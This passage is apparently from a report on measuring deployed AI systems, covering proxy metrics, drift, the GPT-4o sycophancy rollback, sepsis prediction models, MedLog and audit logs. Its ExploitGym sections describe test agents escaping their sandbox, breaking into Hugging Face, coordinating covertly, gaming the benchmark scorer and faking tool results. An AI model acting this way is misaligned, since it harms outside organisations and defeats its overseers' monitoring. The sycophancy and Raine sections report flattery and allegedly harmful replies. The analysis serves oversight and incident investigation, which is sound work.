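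Experts also seemed to get better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate or higher expertise. The comparison adjusted for the kind and estimated value of the work, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

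Part of the gap may come from the method, because models inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of low expertise was that Claude often had to correct the user, and a session full of corrections is also more likely to look like a failure. Differences in how people write could also contribute to the gap. Managers had the highest rate of verified success, and Anthropic suggests they may simply be more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted.

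Anthropic was able to check some of the labels against telemetry, which does not depend on a model's interpretation. Telemetry showed changes to code in more than 90% of the sessions that the classifier had labelled as creating or modifying code. This helps confirm what kind of work took place, but not whether the code was correct. Anthropic also does not know whether people later used the code or discarded it.

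## Performance metrics and outcome data

An outcome is what happens in the world after the model has done its part, such as whether a programmer kept the agent's code. Companies usually watch other numbers because outcomes take longer to arrive. The measurements available for the furniture shop's refund agent fall into four kinds.

| Kind of metric | Example from the shop | When it arrives | What it can miss |
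|---|---|---|---|
| Service metric | Reply time, failed requests | Within seconds | Fast, well-formed answers that are wrong |
| Proxy | Thumbs up, repeat purchases | Minutes to months | Customers who like a wrong answer |
| Input drift | Share of messages about damaged goods | Daily | Whether the agent handles them well |
| True outcome | The customer gets the lamp or money she wanted | Days later, or never | An unsafe step on the way to a good result |

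Service metrics show whether the agent is running, but not whether its answers are correct. Naveed and colleagues point out that a system can remain available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) observe in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that processor and memory readings can stay normal too. If the shop changed its returns policy and nobody updated the agent's instructions, the agent would still quote the old policy at its usual speed.

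A proxy stands in for an outcome that is hard to measure, and it is only useful if it rises and falls with that outcome. A shop that uses customer ratings as a proxy could check this by phoning 200 customers who had rated its AI agent and asking whether they got what they wanted.

Some outcomes cannot be observed. When a bank rejects a loan application on a model's recommendation, it does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid. Its repayment figures could look excellent even if the model's recommendations had led it to reject thousands of reliable borrowers.

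### Measuring a change in inputs

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Changes in inputs are easier to measure because nobody needs to know the correct answers. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how cases divide into categories in two periods. If a category had share *e* in the old period and has share *a* in the new one, then

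PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*),

where Σ means adding up the results for all categories. Suppose that 80% of the shop's messages used to concern late deliveries and 20% damaged goods, and that the split is now 60% to 40%.

| Category | *e* | *a* | *a* − *e* | ln(*a*/*e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late deliveries | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.288 | 0.058 |
| Damaged goods | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |

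The products add up to about 0.20. Each difference has the same sign as its logarithm, so no product can be negative and opposite changes cannot cancel out. The index is zero if the shares stay the same. A smaller shift, to 75% and 25%, would give about 0.014, and a swap to 20% and 80% would give 1.66.

The index contains no information about mistakes. In each row of the next table, the mix of messages shifts from 80/20 to 60/40, and the agent handles each kind exactly as well as before.

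| Success on late deliveries | Success on damaged goods | Overall success before | Overall success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 70% | 90% | 85% |
| 85% | 95% | 87% | 89% |

The population stability index (PSI) can give a reason to review an agent's work, but it does not measure the quality of that work. The same PSI of 0.20 can accompany no change in performance, a decline or an improvement, and performance can collapse while the index stays at zero. For example, if a shop decided to replace damaged goods instead of refunding them, customers might send the same messages as before, but an agent that kept paying refunds would be wrong in every case of damage.

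The result also depends on the categories. If the shop filed both kinds of message under "complaints", it would see no change. If an AI model sorts the messages, as in the aggregate studies of conversations, the index could rise merely because someone updated that model. The formula also fails when a category had no cases in the old period, because it would divide by zero. Analysts must then merge categories or assume a small starting share, which is awkward because a new kind of request is often what they most want to find.

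### How user ratings misled OpenAI

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a proxy metric can improve while the product gets worse. The company published a short account on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model's sycophancy included flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

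Before the release, OpenAI had three main sources of evidence about the model's behaviour.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers who tried the model by hand | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off; some worried about its tone and style |

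An A/B test gives one version of a product to some users and another version to others, then compares the results. OpenAI's tests compare ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. The company released the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well in these tests, and later called this "the wrong call".

During training, a model writes replies and receives rewards that make similar replies more or less likely in future. User ratings had already influenced the model before the A/B test began, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. The model scored well, but because it had been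 trained to win approval, the score was weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

The users' ratings may have been sincere. Claude's users also rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than average, and users can give a thumbs up long before they come to regret a conversation. In its first account, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

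The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Neither account gives the share of replies that were sycophantic or identifies which of these sources revealed the problem.

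OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unwelcome personality traits as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned early trials with volunteers, and promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than an immediate rating, but a user can stay satisfied with harmful advice for months.

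### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so medicine is one of the best fields in which to compare predictions with outcomes. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical-records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection, and early treatment is key to survival. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

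Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC for telling stays with sepsis from the rest was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Epic's fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed* in Becker's Hospital Review.

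At an alert threshold that Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only 843 of the flagged stays, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert could have mattered most.

Epic's figures differed from Michigan's partly because the two defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that defining sepsis by billing codes alone was imprecise and did not capture what matters to patients.

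A model's measured performance depends as much on when its scores were recorded as on how the outcome is defined. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of the scores that the model had given about 77,000 adult patients in routine care. The AUROC was 0.87 for scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, close to chance, for scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Doctors order blood cultures when they already suspect an infection, and the researchers think the model was probably picking up signs of that suspicion in the records. If so, it could score well without giving doctors new information.

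These results concern the original model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version did better in all four systems, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. More than 100 health organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

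False alarms remain common. When the researchers set the new version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested version 2 on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham hospital group. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, another sign of suspected sepsis. The 2026 study of four health systems found much smaller drops, so it is uncertain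 how much version 2 still relies on doctors' suspicions.

The result also depends on what counts as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but only 0.62 when every score was evaluated separately. The second figure better reflects the situation of a doctor looking at the latest score on a screen.

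### MedLog

Researchers could do these studies because the hospitals had stored both scores and outcomes. No widely adopted standard requires this. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose such a standard, MedLog, with a separate record for each use of a model. They introduced it in October 2025 and later added results from four deployments. The right-hand column below shows an invented prediction about a missed appointment.

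| MedLog field | Content | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, event number, version of MedLog | 3 March, 08:00, event 7140 |
| Model instance | Model and version | No-show model, version 4 |
| User identity | Person or program that called the model | Overnight scheduling program |
| Target identity | Person or thing the output concerns | Patient 2206 |
| Inputs | Data the model received | Age, past attendance, time of visit |
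| Internal artifacts | Optional details, such as reasoning or confidence | Influence of each input |
| Outputs | What staff or patients see | 22% chance of a missed visit |
| Outcomes | What followed, where known | Patient did not attend |
| User feedback | Ratings or comments | "Phone number out of date" |

The software builds each record in stages. It sends the first message when the model starts work, so a record exists even if the model fails. Later messages carry the same event number, which lets a hospital add an outcome weeks afterwards. The furniture shop could use the same method to attach the customer's letter about her lamp to the refund, although someone would still have to recognise that the two are related.

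| Place | Task | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warn of organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Follow the severity of tetanus with a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answer questions for reports on sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predict missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

In the Bern records, the average predicted risk for patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since their last lactate test grew from under two hours to more than 22. This fault was dangerous because a doctor could have taken the falling score as a sign that the patient was improving, when it only meant that the data was old. Earlier researchers had looked for this effect and found it small, but they had excluded periods with missing measurements, where the problem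 is worst.

In San Diego, records showed that a language model gave the same answer in 95.4% of comparisons between repeated runs. This figure measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

The Mount Sinai Health System in New York deployed another Epic model, which predicts whether patients will miss their appointments. Its AUROC from May to December 2025 was a modest 0.646. Noori and colleagues linked the records to National Weather Service data on heat waves, thunderstorms, flash floods and winter storms. Patients missed about 18.8% of appointments on ordinary days and, on average, 5.46 percentage points more during severe weather, when the model's AUROC fell by as much as 0.084, to about 0.56. A likely explanation is that storms keep people at home who normally attend, and the model had learned mainly from ordinary days.

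An overall average can hide large errors in a small group of records. Patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, while the model predicted 31.7%. But evening appointments were only 2,122 of the 2.9 million records, too few to change the average much.

### From a decline to its cause

The New York figures show that predictions were worse in severe weather, but not exactly why. Noori and colleagues compared days with severe weather with all other clinic days, and those days may differ in other ways. Winter storms come when holidays and illness also affect attendance. Clinics may reschedule visits before a storm, and the model already overestimated the risk for appointments that staff had changed. A better comparison would match each affected clinic with a similar one outside the storm's path on the same day. If the model got worse only at the affected clinics, the weather would be the most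 likely cause. To find out whether rescheduling played a part, researchers would also need to compare changed and unchanged appointments within those clinics.

Outcomes are even harder to interpret when people act on the predictions. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how clinicians can prevent the event a model predicted, which changes the outcome later used to evaluate the model. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, and prompt treatment prevents 40 of those cases. Because doctors acted on the flags, the records will show sepsis in only ten of the 100 patients, and the model will seem to have become less accurate.

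The bias can also favor the model. The 2026 study of four health systems defined sepsis as requiring a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could turn a doubtful case into a recorded one. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not rise when the new version was introduced. Their definition also left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

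One solution is to run the model silently. Dutta and colleagues stored version 2's scores without showing them to staff, so the scores could not influence treatment. This gives a cleaner measure of accuracy but cannot show whether alerts help patients. To test that, researchers need a comparable group that does not receive alerts.

Random assignment is the most reliable way to create a comparison group. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Over 28 days, the median time patients spent alive and out of hospital rose from 22.5 to 24.1 days. Because the alert and the pharmacist's help were provided together, the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

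Other designs work when assigning individual patients at random is impractical. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reviews a trial by Scott and colleagues in which sites switched on septic-shock alerts in random order. Early treatment was about as common with the alerts (39.0%) as without them (38.9%). Gallo and colleagues instead compared patients just above and just below the score that triggered an alert and a meeting between nurse and physician. These patients should otherwise be nearly alike, and the share whose care had to be escalated fell by 10.4 percentage points at the threshold. That estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, not to the most seriously ill.

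In the Bern deployment, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% at other times. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or the patients' worsening condition may have prompted both the alarms and the tests. MedLog recorded only patients whose doctors received alerts, so its log alone can't separate these explanations. But the deployment was part of a larger trial in which two halves of the intensive care unit work with and without alerts in a random sequence, so the trial can test whether alerts reduce deaths and organ failure.

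The furniture shop could run a simpler experiment by randomly assigning customers to the old or new version of its agent during the same weeks, then counting how many write again about the same order within 14 days. That count would be closer to the true outcome than a thumbs up, but a customer who gave up and bought her lamp elsewhere would still be counted as a success.

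## Logs in the reconstruction of incidents and in court

Incident investigators try to establish what happened in a single case, who did it, and who could have stopped it, whereas usage studies measure how often something happens. The best-documented AI case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. During the test, some of OpenAI's agents got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face.

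These agents were being tested and were not serving customers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards turned off. The case still matters for deployed models because several organisations held parts of the evidence, as would happen if a customer's agent broke into another company.

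### Who held the evidence

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events and concludes that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack. The company could not tell which model the agents used. It suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, and did not mention the possibility of a developer's own test.

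Much of this log came from a machine that the attacker had used. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later account, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered the record of these actions from the agent's logs on an outside code sandbox. If the agents had wiped that sandbox, Hugging Face would have known much less about what they did.

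OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, but at first had no reason to connect them with Hugging Face.

| Holder | Records | What they helped to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Security alerts, more than 17,000 actions, a list of stolen credentials | Which systems the attacker entered, and when |
| OpenAI | Transcripts with reasoning, network alerts, messages between agents | Which test runs were responsible |
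| A storage company that OpenAI does not name | Files that the agents had left in a user's account | That both companies were investigating the same attack |
| METR and Redwood Research | Copies of messages and about 1,300 transcripts, supplied by OpenAI | How the agents cooperated, and why they joined |

Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations. OpenAI invited them to investigate, and they spent six days at its offices. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

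### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how the company discovered its own part in the attack. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and began stopping the runs that afternoon, but still saw no link to Hugging Face.

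On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from the storage account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the attack, and that it had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

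The matching credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. But the attacker also used OpenAI's server and the same storage account, which made a coincidence much less likely. The three matches justified OpenAI's public statement on 21 July. With the transcripts, investigators could later trace individual actions to particular runs.

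Identifying the company was easier than identifying each agent. The agents communicated through an improvised message board on a server that supplied them with software, and signed their posts with names they had chosen. Any agent could post under another's name, and at least one did so by accident. Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether each name belonged to one agent. With a fuller set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the run that produced it, and they concluded that the names were usually reliable.

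### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

None of the alerts OpenAI describes came from the attack on Hugging Face itself. The alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, concerned later actions against OpenAI's own systems. But OpenAI had received earlier warnings about what its agents were doing.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents use a message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices some of this |
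| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning of the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' traffic knocks the software server offline | Responders find that someone has gained administrator control, take the server down and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | None described |
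| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None described |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads to the discovery of the link | OpenAI stops the tests and informs Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. These are different failures, since a logged event can go unread, or a responder can read about it without telling anyone who has the authority to act. The people who answered the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, knew about the message board. OpenAI says that in early July its significance was still not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

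A claim about what "OpenAI knew" therefore needs to be supported by the record of each alert, the notes of the person who handled it, and any message that passed it on, as well as the agents' logs. OpenAI's account of its own staff is plausible and unflattering, but no outsider has confirmed it. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the company's response.

The length of the delay depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI discovered the link nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face, 12 days after the agents regained internet access, and 69 days after the first known message on a board, on 12 May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* uses a similarly early starting point, reporting that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the incident. Nine days is a fair measure of how long OpenAI took to trace the break-in, but 69 days is a better measure of how long it left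 the underlying problem unsolved.

### A longer delay in Australia

The delay was much longer in a case involving an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal was accessed on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From first access until OpenAI knew | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
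| From then until the affected organisation knew of OpenAI's role | Same day | 10 to 40 days |
| Total | 9 days | 84 days |

The Medicare figures are ranges because OpenAI is known only to have become aware of the access sometime in August. Even if that happened on 31 August, the latest possible date, the government did not learn of the access for another ten days. Better monitoring could have alerted OpenAI sooner, but it could not have shortened the time between OpenAI becoming aware and the government finding out, which depended on what people did once they knew.

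The comparison also makes OpenAI's detection in July look better than it was. Hugging Face had found the intruder, replaced credentials and published a notice before OpenAI made the connection, so OpenAI could check its evidence against a well-advanced investigation. A victim that had noticed nothing could have confirmed much less. Evidence can also be lost during a long delay, because an organisation that keeps logs for 30 days will have deleted its entries for 18 June by late July.

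### How investigators counted agents and messages

Wijk and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Each agent was one run of a model on its own assigned task, and some agents were runs of the same model.

The agents had put their messages into the names of folders on the server. Of the roughly 20 million files and folders in the relevant part of the server, about 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", which the agents used to mark their messages. Most of these entries were fragments of larger files, so simply counting them would have given a total about 17 times too high. After joining the fragments, the investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, and they estimated that the unclassified entries contained a few thousand more.

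The investigators needed transcripts to count agents. OpenAI first gave them about 285, selected partly by searching for signs of the intrusion, so this set was bound to exaggerate the share of agents that attacked. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board, whether or not the agent had attacked anyone. This wider set is a much better basis for the count, although some of the report's findings still come from the first one.

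To test how complete the set was, Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, up to 3% of the activity could have been missing, so the test supports "nearly all" but nothing more exact. Many transcripts also lacked short stretches, partly because the agents' environments had reset. Allowing for those gaps, the investigators believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

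The order of events is less certain than the totals. The transcripts had approximate start and end times for each run but none for the steps between, so the investigators estimated those and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The estimates are adequate for showing that hundreds of agents joined on 11 July, but they are weaker evidence of which of two agents produced an idea first when only a few minutes separated them.

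OpenAI's report says that an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. The two reports also differ on whether agents altered the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had faked the recorded result of a tool call. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The reports may be referring to different logs, but neither explains the difference, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

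All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and the agents seem to have been trying to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer rather than people. Fakes therefore probably didn't change the main story, but a successful one would be hard to find, and the investigators acknowledge that they cannot rule one out.

### How firmly the logs support METR's reading of motive

Hugging Face and the METR and Redwood investigators agree that the agents wanted to cheat in the test, but differ on what they hoped to find. In the account that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to "steal the test solutions". Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write that account, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that finding answers mattered less.

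Hugging Face had to infer motive from actions, and a search for solutions looks much like a search for information about the scorer. The METR and Redwood investigators could also read what the agents wrote before acting. They had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, and an agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
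|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

We cannot tell from these figures which aim came first, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the leading reasons (97 + 89 = 186). When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that the two were often hard to separate, because an agent might read an earlier attempt to find out how the scorer had judged it. They did not have time to check the labels in detail, and agents that joined in the busiest hour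 may have differed from those that joined at other times.

The labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators had little choice, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. But they found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had described a malicious code change in harmless-sounding terms. They saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had.

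The sequence of events is better evidence for their reading. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string that proved it had broken into the target. Days before the attack, agents on the board had worked out how to predict these strings, and one had confirmed the method against a real example. But they thought this was not enough, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. An agent that believed this would have little use for an answer key but good reason to study the scorer.

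OpenAI's test did not include that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the predicted strings. Their mistake does not weaken the evidence of motive, because motive depends on what they believed. Together, the messages and the order of events are strong evidence that the scorer was one of the group's main aims. They do not show exactly how much each of the two motives contributed, and individual agents often joined with no plan beyond looking around for something useful.

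The transcripts are also good evidence of what some agents understood. One wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Such remarks make it hard to call the attack an innocent misunderstanding of the instructions. But they come from the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out part of what drove their actions.

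### From one incident to a rate or a cause

About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack, but the investigators included only agents that had used the board, so this is not an estimate of the share of OpenAI's agents that would attack another company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests and withheld the exact number. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of the total if there were 20,000 agents and 1.4% if there were 50,000. The agents also influenced one another, so their 700 decisions to join provide much less information than 700 independent tests.

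Neither percentage applies to customers, because the tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and some agents had far more time to reason than the products allow. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using a commercial product's instructions and software could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. This suggests that the setting matters a great deal, but the result still comes from a test, which OpenAI ran after it knew which behaviour to look for.

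The logs offer a strong clue about why agents turned to the message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The comparison can be written as

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents that cannot succeed honestly have more reason to cheat. But an unsolved task is also likely to keep an agent working for longer, which gives it more time to find the board, and the figure does not separate these effects.

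It does not explain why the agents were willing to break into another company. OpenAI traces that to training. It searched old training records and found that agents had sometimes received rewards for solutions that exploited weaknesses in their environment. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The explanation is reasonable, since rewarded behaviour tends to increase, but a rise over time cannot show how much those rewards contributed to the attack. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without the faulty rewards and put it through the same test.

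Outsiders have not examined this part of the evidence either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Formally, their period began on 26 June, but almost all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. The model's training was outside their remit. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address it. METR accepts that such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

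OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could publish. It could remove any non-public information and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Wijk and colleagues say the removals did not affect their conclusions, except where noted. They also admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again influenced some of their decisions about wording. Their candour makes the report more credible, but a body with a legal right to the records would not face that pressure.

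### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Courts can compel companies to produce records, but the parties may still draw opposite conclusions from them. *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns ordinary consumer use of ChatGPT. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, and in August his parents sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death.

The complaint quotes from months of his conversations. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and drew him away from people who might have helped. It also cites safety scores, alleging that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

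In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that the complaint quoted selectively and that the full history showed ChatGPT directing him more than 100 times to seek help. It also said that his difficulties began before he used ChatGPT, and that he had evaded its safeguards and broken its terms of use. The complaint and the answer are pleadings that set out each side's case, not findings by a court.

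The two counts do not contradict each other, because ChatGPT could have recommended help more than 100 times and still have given dangerous replies in the same conversations. A reader would need the complete transcript, in order, to see what followed each recommendation and whether the replies changed over time. The number of flags would show that software had assigned high scores to certain messages, but not that an employee saw them. As with OpenAI's alert of 27 June, establishing what people knew would take other records, such as those showing who received the flags and what the company's rules required them to do.

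Causation is even harder to establish from logs. A complete transcript can establish what a user and ChatGPT wrote to each other, and its timestamps can place those messages before or after other events, but it cannot show what the user would have done if the replies had been different or if the user had never used ChatGPT. To judge that, a court would have to weigh the conversations alongside medical evidence and testimony from people who knew the user.

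## What makes an audit trail trustworthy, and what the law requires

Anyone who relies on a log in a dispute needs to know whether someone has changed it. The party that holds the log often has a reason to change it. Suppose the furniture shop's agent paid an 84-euro refund without approval, and a manager later edits the entry to read 48 euros, below the shop's limit of 50. In an ordinary database, the edited entry would look like any other.

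### How a hash chain reveals an edit

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and a small change to the text gives a very different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the previous fingerprint:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *e*(*i*)),

where *e*(*i*) is entry number *i*, *h*(*i*) is its fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, uses a standard hash function called SHA-256 and includes each entry's number in the calculation.

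A toy version is easy to check by hand. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the refund in euros, and keeps the last three digits. With a starting value of 7, a first refund of 42 euros gives 7 × 31 + 42 = 259.

| Entry | Original refund | Original fingerprint | Edited refund | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 259 | 42 | 259 |
| 2 | 84 | 113 | 48 | 077 |
| 3 | 30 | 533 | 30 | 417 |

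If the manager changes only the amount, anyone who recalculates the fingerprint of entry 2 gets 077 instead of the stored 113. If he also replaces 113 with 077, the stored fingerprint of entry 3 no longer matches. He can recalculate that one too, and then the whole log is consistent again. The only remaining evidence of the edit would be a copy of the old final fingerprint, 533, held by someone outside the shop.

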